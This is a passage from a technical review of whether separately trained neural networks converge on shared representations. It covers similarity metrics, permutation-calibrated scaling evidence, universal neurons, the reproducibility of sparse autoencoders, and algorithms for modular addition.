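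Even without studying InceptionV1, a neuroscientist could have guessed that some neurons in the mouse brain respond to differences in fineness. Ding and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people use these differences to separate objects from backgrounds, and often see the finer region as the object. Other experiments had shown that mice use texture for the same purpose. A single success is also hard to weigh without a record of network features that researchers looked for in animals and did not find.

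The match is still some evidence that agreement extends beyond simple edge filters. Shared ancestry can't explain it, though ideas about how the visual cortex builds up tolerance did inspire the design of convolutional networks. Both remaining explanations can account for it. Fine and coarse regions may be part of the best description of any visible scene, or mice and classifiers may both benefit from separating objects from their surroundings with little computation.

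Studying other species could help show how general the feature is. Mice may not be typical even of mammals, because Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that mouse receptive fields differ from the Gabor-like ones of primates. The mouse team names primates as an important next comparison. If monkeys lacked two-part neurons in the primary visual cortex, researchers would still have to check later visual areas, where the feature could arise instead.

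## Does agreement grow with scale, and does it survive controls?

The Platonic hypothesis makes a much broader claim than a single match, such as the detector that mice and classifiers share. It predicts that networks represent the world more similarly as they grow larger and more capable, even if one learned from pictures and the other from text. In 2024 Huh's team published measurements that fit this prediction. Since then, researchers have mostly disputed whether the networks became more alike or only their similarity scores rose.

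### Two scores for a whole layer

Both scores compare two layers on the same *n* inputs. When one network takes pictures and the other takes text, each input is a picture paired with its caption.

For linear CKA, let *X* be a table of the first layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let *Y* be the same table for the second layer. After subtracting each column's average,

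CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The product *X*ᵀ*Y* has one entry for every pair of units, one from each layer, which is large when their activations rise and fall together. The symbol ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The denominator makes the same comparison within each layer, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the *k* inputs closest to each input:

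score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*

Here *A*(*i*) is the set of *k* inputs closest to input *i* in the first layer, and *B*(*i*) is the same set for the second layer. If *k* is 10 and the layers share three of these neighbours on average, the score is 0.3. The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are or on anything beyond them.

### The measurements from 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's ten nearest neighbours to measure agreement. They grouped the networks by how many of 19 image tasks each could solve. The networks that solved the most tasks agreed most with one another, while the weaker ones varied more.

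The networks that solved few tasks may instead have disagreed because they learned from unusual and dissimilar images. Of the 78 networks, 49 were small and shared a single design, but nearly all of these were trained on different sets of images, many of them synthetic. Mahner and colleagues studied 162 networks, trained mostly on everyday photographs, and found almost no relationship between agreement and either size or accuracy.

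Huh and colleagues compared language models from three families with vision transformers trained in five ways, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each pair of models, they scored every layer of one against every layer of the other and kept the best score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The vision models trained to match pictures with captions agreed most with the language models. Longer, more detailed captions also raised the scores.

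The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that the two models shared about 1.6 of every ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

They had tried CKA first and found only "a very weak trend", even among vision models. They argued that CKA is too strict because it takes every distance into account, including ones whose exact size may not matter, such as how dissimilar an orange is from Bill Gates. That is a fair reason to compare nearest neighbours instead, but the main evidence still came from the measure that showed the trend most clearly, and the trend became less clear as they counted more neighbours.

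### Wide layers look alike by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first is width, the number of units in a layer.

Suppose two layers of 100 units each are unrelated, with every activation drawn independently from a bell curve. Their CKA would be 0 with unlimited inputs, but with 1,000 inputs, any two units have a small accidental correlation, whose square averages about 1/1,000. There are 10,000 pairs of units across the layers, so these squares add up to about 10 in the numerator. In the denominator, the units' perfect correlations with themselves contribute 100, and accidental correlations within a layer add about 10. The score is therefore about 10/110, or 0.09.

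| Units in each layer | Accidents between layers | Units matching themselves | Accidents within a layer | Chance CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 8,000 | 64,000 | 8,000 | 64,000 | 0.89 |

In general, chance CKA for two such layers of width *d* is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *n* is the number of test inputs. In the comparison of pictures with text, the widest layers had eight times as many units as there were test inputs.

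Width also inflates the score of related layers. Suppose two layers have 1,000 units each, and every unit has a correlation of 0.5 with one partner in the other layer and none with the rest. The true CKA is 0.25, but with 1,000 inputs the expected estimate is about (250 + 1,000)/2,000, or 0.63.

The neighbour score hardly has this problem. It compares each input's ten nearest neighbours in two layers, chosen from the other 999 inputs, so the share expected to match by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) = 10/999, or about 0.01, whatever the layers' widths.

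Real layers usually have a lower chance level than the table suggests, because most of their variance lies in relatively few directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that replaces the number of units with an effective number of directions. If two layers each have 4,000 units but effectively use only 50 directions, their chance CKA on 1,000 inputs is 50/999, or about 0.05. Chance therefore differs from layer to layer even within one model.

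### The best of many layer pairs

The second problem is that deeper models have more layer pairs from which to take the best score. Two models with ten layers each have 100 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 would average 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours deeper models.

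Choosing the highest-scoring pair of layers makes little difference to the neighbour score. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation of a chance score is roughly 0.001, so even the best of 1,000 unrelated layer pairs would score only about 0.013, far below 0.16. The choice affects CKA more because its chance level can be high and varies between layers, so searching for the maximum tends to find pairs with a high chance level.

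### Shuffling the captions

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both problems with a permutation test. The researchers leave the activations of both models as they are but match each picture with a randomly chosen caption. Any agreement that remains is accidental. They apply the same shuffled order to every layer, again keep the best layer pair, and repeat this a few hundred times. The score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes a threshold *τ*, and

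calibrated score = (observed score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

with 0 for anything below the threshold. A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 becomes 0.15.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures as the 2024 study. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models.

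| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA, which corrects for width by formula | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removed most of the growth in CKA but nearly none of the growth in shared neighbours. All 204 pairs still agreed more than chance on both kinds of measure. However, a version of CKA that responds only to very close inputs showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs. The models therefore seem to agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are.

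The researchers concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. They called this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student. They found the same pattern between video and text, although small video models agreed little with any language model.

### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues object to taking the best layer pair before calibrating. The threshold then depends mostly on the highest chance level, which may come from a different pair than the highest real score. Calibration can therefore penalise one pair for the chance level of another.

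An invented example shows the effect. In both models below, the layer with the best real score has a chance level of 0.10.

| | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best CKA in any layer pair | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Highest chance level in any layer pair | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Calibrated with the highest chance level | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Calibrated with the best layer's own chance level | 0.44 | 0.56 |

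The large model agrees more with the vision model according to the last row but less according to the row above it. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that real thresholds follow the highest chance level. It tested four families of language models, correlating model size with CKA before and after calibration.

| Language-model family | Trend before | Trend after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
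| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling in size while the threshold rose by only 0.006. When Shi and colleagues used the middle or last layer instead of searching for the best one, calibrated CKA still trended in the same direction as it had with the search in each of the four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

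That conclusion seems right, but their explanation is incomplete. For LLaMA-1, they also calibrated each layer pair separately before taking the best one. They had predicted that the trend would keep its direction, but it reversed to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each. Three sizes can be ordered in six ways, so even a perfect trend has at least a one in six chance of being a coincidence.

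The unbiased version of CKA raises another doubt about the 2026 calibration result. Calibration should hardly affect this version, because its chance level is zero for every layer and, with 1,024 inputs, its chance scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.001. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06, yet in the earlier table the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The two analyses group the models differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Until someone explains it, the table is weak evidence that global growth was only an effect of width and depth.

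Even the neighbour trend depends on how outliers are handled. Some units in transformers have extremely large activations, which Huh and colleagues cut off before comparing layers. With this step, the correlation between model size and the neighbour score in the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.84; without it, the correlation was −0.92. The CKA trend reversed in the same way. Cutting off outliers is sensible because a few huge values can dominate every distance, but the growth in agreement may hold only for the trimmed activations, not for everything the model represents.

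### Larger and less tidy data

In a very mixed collection of only 1,024 pictures, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and two models can agree on them because there is nothing closer to choose. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when closer pictures are available. One of them, Alexei Efros, had argued that captioned Wikipedia pictures make agreement look too easy.

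One test kept the same 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, after removing near-duplicates. For one vision model and one language model, the agreement score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Both models found closer matches in the larger collections, but they found different ones. For a photograph of a car, for instance, the vision model's closest match might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

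A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, which is tiny in a collection that large. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance shows only partial agreement. The score stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed ten neighbours, but 1% of 15 million pictures is 150,000 neighbours for each one. The models therefore agree on broad categories of content but not on how to arrange the items within a category.

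This changes the meaning of the Aristotelian result. The "local" agreement that survived calibration was agreement about the nearest 1%, which is fairly coarse.

*Back into Plato's Cave* also found that the rise in agreement with language ability levelled off when the original test was rerun with more recent language models, and that the rise was much weaker when the search covered a million pictures. Agreement also fell when a picture could have several valid captions or a caption could have several pictures, as is usually the case in real data. The original test gave every picture exactly one caption.

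Shi and colleagues correctly reply that a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance in a larger collection, so at least part of the collapse comes from testing at a finer scale. But in their own measurements, which always used ten neighbours in collections of 256 to 16,384 pictures, a finer scale didn't lower every score equally.

| Pair of models | Fall in the score when the collection doubles |
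| --- | --- |
| Copies of one language model with different seeds | Less than 1% |
| Two vision models | 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | 33% |
| Unrelated representations | 50% |

Copies of one model agree almost as well in fine detail as in outline, so the finer test shows a real difference between vision and language models. Agreement also falls between pairs of vision models, whereas Koepke and colleagues described agreement between models for the same kind of data as stable. The two teams used different models and collections, so how far vision models share fine detail may depend on which ones are compared.

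### What the models agree about

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the neighbour score and CKA differ in two respects. The neighbour score covers only nearby inputs, while CKA covers all of them. The neighbour score also measures only *which* inputs are related, while CKA measures *how strongly* they are related. So if models agree on neighbours but not on distances, the important distinction may not be the one between local and global.

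To separate these, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs into one network. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, it grew with model capability much as the neighbour score did.

They then counted a shared link fully only if it had the same relative length in both models, and gradually made this requirement stricter. When a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight to about 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. The scores' growth with capability also flattened. From these results, You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations between inputs, both nearby and across the whole set, but much less on distances.

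The evidence is stronger for distances than for global relations. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as the score for one nearest neighbour. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but it isn't clear that this number grows with model size.

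Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks would agree more on which inputs are neighbours than on the distances between them. They assume that each input has a few attributes from a long list, and that a network represents the input as a weighted sum of directions, one for each of its attributes, plus noise. Two inputs that share many attributes will then be close in any network that represents those attributes well. The distance between them also depends on the weight the network gives each attribute, which can vary with architecture and training.

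Unlike the scores, this explanation refers directly to features. To test it, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on different models and compared the lists of active entries. These lists usually agreed across models more closely than the original activations did. That supports the idea of shared attributes, but the comparison still measured how whole sets of inputs are arranged. It didn't show that particular entries in one model matched particular entries in another.

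They also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, agreed more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error would be. More training data could therefore make models more alike just by reducing noise.

Bangachev and colleagues also dispute the width explanation. They point out that trained representations are far from random, and in 30 models they found that wider layers had attribute directions closer to perpendicular, which should reduce interference and increase real agreement. This may well explain part of the rise in agreement. But it doesn't refute the permutation test, which shuffles real activations and doesn't assume they are random. In pairs of trained vision models tested on the same 1,024 pictures, the threshold from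 shuffling rose with layer width, so width can inflate the agreement score even if it also improves the representation.

### What a scaling claim now needs

Researchers who claim that agreement grows with scale should choose the layers in advance, or choose them on one set of inputs and test them on another. They should apply the shuffle test to the exact procedure they report. They should also check that the trend survives reasonable changes in how outliers are treated, since the BLOOMZ result shows that this treatment can matter.

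Shuffling gives the right baseline for unrelated inputs, but it doesn't show that training produced the agreement. In Mahner and colleagues' study, untrained vision networks still agreed with one another after a shuffle-based correction, and untrained language models can also resemble one another. A scaling study therefore needs untrained networks of every size as controls, especially when both networks receive the same kind of data.

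The result should cover several levels of detail, such as the nearest 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of a large collection. Scores for two training runs of the same model would show how much agreement is realistic at each level. A score of 0.16 would be close to that level of agreement if two such runs reached 0.2, but far below it if they reached 0.9.

The hardest part of testing whether agreement grows with scale is separating size from everything that usually changes with it. Within a family of published models, the larger ones are also wider and deeper, and across families they differ in training data as well. Training a series of networks that differ in only one of these would show which one matters, but the series would need more than three sizes.

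The growth in shared neighbours between vision and language models has so far passed the shuffle test mostly on one small, tidy set of pictures. This supports the modest claim that more capable models agree more about broad categories. The one-best-description view depends on the growth continuing and extending to finer detail, but results with newer models and larger collections suggest otherwise. The shared-pressures view predicts such a limit, since captions and pictures share the general subject but much less of the detail. Huh and colleagues also allowed for a limit, so the two views would differ mainly on whether richer data can remove it. Koepke and colleagues report that richer captions have not yet done so.

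## Do separately trained language models share neurons, features and algorithms?

Language models that differ only in their seed share just a few per cent of their neurons. General strategies, such as placing numbers on a circle, are much more similar across networks, but the ways networks carry out those strategies are less similar. It is less clear how far networks share features, because the tool researchers use to find features gives different results each time they train it.

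### Neurons that recur across seeds

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn by predicting each token from the ones before it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2, a 2019 transformer, that had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The researchers chose these conditions because they favour agreement, so models that differ more would presumably share fewer neurons.

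They ran the models on 100 million tokens and found each neuron's best-correlated partner in each of the other four copies. To allow for chance matches, they also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the other copy's neurons, much as Kapoor and colleagues compared units with a rotated layer. They then calculated

excess correlation = average over the four copies of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

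and counted a neuron as universal if the result was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best match of 0.85 among neurons and 0.25 among mixtures has an excess of 0.60, so it qualifies. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and 4.2% in the small GPT-2.

Neurons that mix features match poorly even when two models share those features, so these low figures don't show that the models represent different things. The neurons that do recur seem to represent one feature each, since they are inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few.

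| Type of universal neuron | What activates it |
| --- | --- |
| Single token | A particular word or piece of a word |
| Alphabet | One letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it |
| Previous token | The token just before, such as a comma |
| Position | A certain place in the text |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms |
| Topic | A subject, such as medicine or places in Japan |

Many of these neurons are near-duplicates of others in the same model, so the models share fewer distinct features than neurons.

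Gurnee and colleagues found more agreement between models when they looked at how neurons affect predictions. Some neurons in the later layers raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. Neurons that raise probabilities become more common from about halfway through the network until near the end, where neurons that lower them are more common. All five medium-sized copies followed this pattern, as did five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). So models can have the same kinds of neurons at similar depths even though most of their individual neurons have no match in other models.

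### When universal neurons form and how much they matter

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) measured five small GPT-2 models a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7% over that period. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. Most had therefore formed before the first checkpoint, but the study doesn't show when.

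The percentages depend heavily on the cutoff, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. At the last checkpoint, lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 doubled the share to 11.3%, and raising it to 0.6 reduced the share to 2.4%.

To test whether universal neurons matter, Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of these neurons to zero. This changed the models' predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. Doing the same to non-universal neurons had almost no effect. This contrast is hard to interpret. The researchers describe removing *all* the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, and it is difficult to believe that this would barely change a model's predictions. If they removed a smaller control group, we would need to know its size, which they don't give. Universal neurons also tend to have unusually large weights,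 so removing them might do more damage whether or not other models share them. A fairer test would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons with similar weights.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Sparse autoencoders should avoid the problem of mixed neurons, but each autoencoder has its own random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. Both were trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order, and each learned a dictionary of 32,768 entries.

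Each entry has an encoder direction as well as a decoder direction. The encoder direction determines when the entry becomes active. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

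Only 42% of the entries passed. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 entries from Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. Adding more seeds only slowly increased the share of entries with a counterpart. Among nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The autoencoders in each comparison were all trained on the same model, so differences between models can't explain their disagreement. Two different models might therefore have the same features even if their dictionaries share 30% of their entries. To interpret a figure like that, researchers first need to know how well two dictionaries for one model agree.

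The overlap also depends on the autoencoder's design and training. It was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. An older type of autoencoder, which enforces sparseness with a penalty instead of a fixed number of active entries, was more consistent. Earlier studies that used smaller dictionaries of this type had reported over 90% agreement.

At least some of the unmatched entries are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted fairly accurately when it would be active. But its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A single dictionary can therefore miss patterns that are present in the activations.

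Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Larger dictionaries overlap less, probably because they split broad features into narrower ones and the seed affects where the splits fall. The model could still have a definite list of features, with each autoencoder recovering a different part of it, but then one might expect larger dictionaries to overlap more, because each would cover more of the list.

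### Matching features between models

Researchers cannot directly compare directions in two models, because each model has its own axes. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead paired features that were active on the same tokens. This works only if both models split text into tokens in the same way, so they mostly compared closely related models, such as two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

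They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs whose strongest tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several entries shared a partner. Usually about a fifth of the pairs remained. They then used two scores to test whether the remaining entries were arranged the same way in both models, and compared each score with the result for randomly shuffled pairs.

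| Test on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Matched pairs | Shuffled pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well linear maps line up the two sets of directions | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| How well the distances between directions agree | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

Both scores are far above chance, but agreement is strong only on the looser test, which allows any linear map. Some groups of related entries also matched well. For entries about emotions in two small Pythia models, the first score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For entries about countries in two generations of Gemma, the score did not differ from that of shuffled pairs by a statistically significant amount.

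Lan and colleagues selected this fifth because its entries already responded to the same words, so the high scores do not apply to whole dictionaries. The other four-fifths are not good evidence that the models differ, because even two dictionaries for the same model differ considerably.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares two different architectures, transformers and Mamba. A transformer can access earlier tokens directly, whereas Mamba carries a running summary of them from one token to the next. The paper reports that most features were similar in the two architectures. It also found similar induction circuits, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token the last time it appeared, though it mentions "some nuances".

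This is more informative than agreement between seeds, because the two architectures move information through the text in different ways. But "most" is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because they required entries to have nearly the same directions, whereas Wang and colleagues matched entries by how their activations correlated. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for several models at once and found correlations between models 1.8 times as high as when they matched separate dictionaries afterwards, though joint training also pushes the entries to agree.

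### Adding on a clock

Researchers can rarely trace a whole algorithm in a large language model, so the most detailed comparisons use small networks trained on one problem. The best-studied problem is modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by a fixed number *n*. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 8 + 7 = 3.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how small transformers do modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The sum is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3.

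A network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to add angles by multiplying:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

For 8 and 7, this gives (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, which is the cosine of 90 degrees. The corresponding formula for the sine gives 1. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so the margin is small.

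A second circle increases the correct answer's lead. If each step on it is 150 degrees instead of 30, then 2 and 4 score −0.87 there, while 3 again scores 1. When the network adds the scores from both circles, 3 gets a total of 2, its neighbours get 0, and the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, get 1, so the lead grows from 0.13 to 1. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight circles, each with its own step size, or frequency.

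### Adding on a pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that start with the same circles but average the two points instead of adding their angles. The average usually lies inside the circle. For 8 and 7, it lies in the direction of 225 degrees, halfway between them. Doubling that angle gives 450 degrees, so the answer is again 3.

The average of two points on nearly opposite sides of the circle is close to the centre, so its direction is only a weak signal. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score as the clock's score multiplied by |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, where *k* is the size of one step.

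| Numbers added | Right answer | Its score on a clock | Its score on a pizza |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 9 and 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 7 and 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

A pizza network can't add 7 and 1 with only one circle. It needs another on which the two numbers are not opposite each other.

The pizza method has the advantage of not multiplying its inputs. It needs only absolute values, which a network can compute with two ReLUs, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Zhong and colleagues found it in transformers with constant attention, which give both inputs equal weight whatever their values. McCracken and colleagues add that the training settings can change which method a network learns, and that some networks contain both. Comparing only how the networks represent numbers would have missed the difference between the methods.

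### One algorithm or several?

Also in 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the clock idea to other operations, such as combining two ways of reordering a list. They proposed that networks represent each reordering as a matrix and combine reorderings by multiplying the matrices. They described their evidence on universality as mixed, because the networks all learned circuits from one family, but which ones each network learned was arbitrary. Even the shared method, matrix multiplication, is in doubt. According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and others later studied networks that had learned the reordering task under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sorting the possible answers into sets.

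McCracken and colleagues argue that a version of this mechanism also covers the clock and pizza algorithms. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. If the answer to a sum on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3, it must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. If it also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, which only 3, 7 and 11 do, it must be 3.

A prime number such as 67 can't be broken down like this, but neurons can do something similar. If a neuron's response follows a wave with 11 peaks around a circle of 67 numbers, the peaks are about 6.1 apart, so it responds strongly to numbers such as 0, 6, 12 and 18 and less strongly to their neighbours. Each neuron narrows the answer down to an approximate set of numbers, and neurons with other frequencies rule out the wrong ones.

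McCracken and colleagues proved that randomly chosen frequencies are good enough and that the number a network needs grows only with the logarithm of *n*. By their formula, four frequencies for *n* = 113 and eight for *n* = 11,300 are enough to give the right answer at least an even chance of leading every other answer by 0.1 per frequency. The researchers trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention on a wide range of *n*, and the number of frequencies grew this slowly in all of them.

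Whether this makes them one algorithm depends on how much detail matters. A sufficiently abstract description could cover almost any two solutions. This description is more specific than that, since the number of frequencies could have contradicted it. But predicting a network's errors still requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. The results fit weak universality much better than strong universality, because the general strategy recurs while the frequencies and steps vary.

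Results from modular addition may also overstate how much networks vary, because it is an easy task and, by the contravariance principle, easy tasks allow more solutions than hard ones.

### The same pattern without the same structure

Language models trained on ordinary text also develop periodic representations of numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. An embedding is the list of values a model first uses to represent a token. In every model they examined, these values contained strong waves that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The models included transformers, recurrent models and older methods that give each word a fixed list of values.

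The same waves appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so finding them in many models is weaker evidence of broad agreement than it seems. Fu and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test. They trained a linear classifier to read a number's remainder from its embedding, such as the remainder after dividing by 10, which is the last digit. They scored the classifier from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect) and compared models of similar size trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

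| Source of the number representations | Waves of period 10? | Score for the last digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Yes | 72 or 85, depending on the optimiser |
| Mamba-2 | Yes | 77 or 80, depending on the optimiser |
| word2vec, an older word-embedding method | Yes | 29 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Yes, stronger than in the transformer | About 0 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | Yes | About 0 |

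The wave can be present without the structure, as a small example shows. Suppose a model represents each number from 0 to 9 by a single value. To get that value, it halves the number, rounds down, multiplies by *B*, and adds 1 if the original number is odd. When *B* is 0.1, the values for even numbers lie between 0 and 0.4 and those for odd numbers between 1 and 1.4, so one cutoff separates them. When *B* is 10, the values are 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 and so on. Odd and even numbers alternate, and no single cutoff classifies more than six of the ten correctly. In both cases, the values for odd numbers are on average 1 higher than those for even numbers, so the wave of period 2 is equally strong.

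The LSTM's failure depends on its lack of residual connections, which let information skip past a layer. When Fu and colleagues added them, its score for the last digit rose to 39.

Whole-layer similarity scores such as CKA can be misleading in a similar way. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* reports moderate CKA between recurrent networks and transformers even on tasks where all of them performed near chance, so the similarity on those tasks can't come from a shared correct algorithm.

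### Where the number features come from

Fu and colleagues then altered the training text to find out what the transformer needed.

| Change to the numbers in the text | Score for the last digit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85 |
| The model can relate at most eight numbers to one another | 77 |
| The model can't relate any two numbers | 45 |
| Sequences of numbers come from other documents | 29 |
| Each number is a random draw with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

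The waves remained after all these changes. The more useful structure depended on both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. This structure may also help with arithmetic, since the normal model learned addition faster than the one trained with random numbers. However, the slower model had also missed everything else that can be learned about numbers from text, so the structure of its embeddings may not explain why it was slower.

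Published models agree almost perfectly on some remainders and disagree on others.

| Model | Parameters | Divided by 2 | Divided by 10 | Divided by 3 | Divided by 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 100 | 99 | −10 | −13 |
| Mamba | 2.8 billion | 100 | 100 | 99 | 6 |
| Falcon-Mamba | 7 billion | 100 | 100 | 49 | −8 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | −10 |
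| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100 | 100 | 99 | 84 |

The near-perfect columns are those where the last digit determines the remainder. The other remainders depend on the whole number, and only the largest model represents all of them well. This could be a sign of convergence with scale, but the models also differ in age and training data, and the smaller Mamba model does better than the larger one on remainders after dividing by 3.

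The most direct evidence about the cause comes from transformers trained only on addition. When long numbers were split into several three-digit tokens, the network had to produce each part of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000. It learned the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 with either of two optimisers. When every number fitted into one token, the task did not require modular arithmetic. What the network learned varied with the optimiser and the seed, and the classifier scored near chance.

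Changing the number system changed the features too. Networks that added in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead. Those that added in base 16 learned arbitrary frequencies and none of the remainders that Fu and colleagues tested, perhaps because 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of two numbers without a common factor. The quantities were the same in every base, so these features reflect how people write numbers and how the model splits them into tokens, as the shared-pressures view would predict. Someone who believes in a single best description could reply that each notation has its own, but the features would still depend on the notation.

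## Which interpretability findings carry over to another model?

Findings about the number features of a network that adds in base 10 would not carry over to one that adds in base 15. Findings carry over better between models trained on similar text, but how well depends on the kind of finding. Descriptions of what a feature responds to often hold in other small models. The general plan of a circuit can also hold, though the specific components usually change. Directions that detect a concept tend to transfer better than directions that change the model's behaviour.

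### One dictionary for four models

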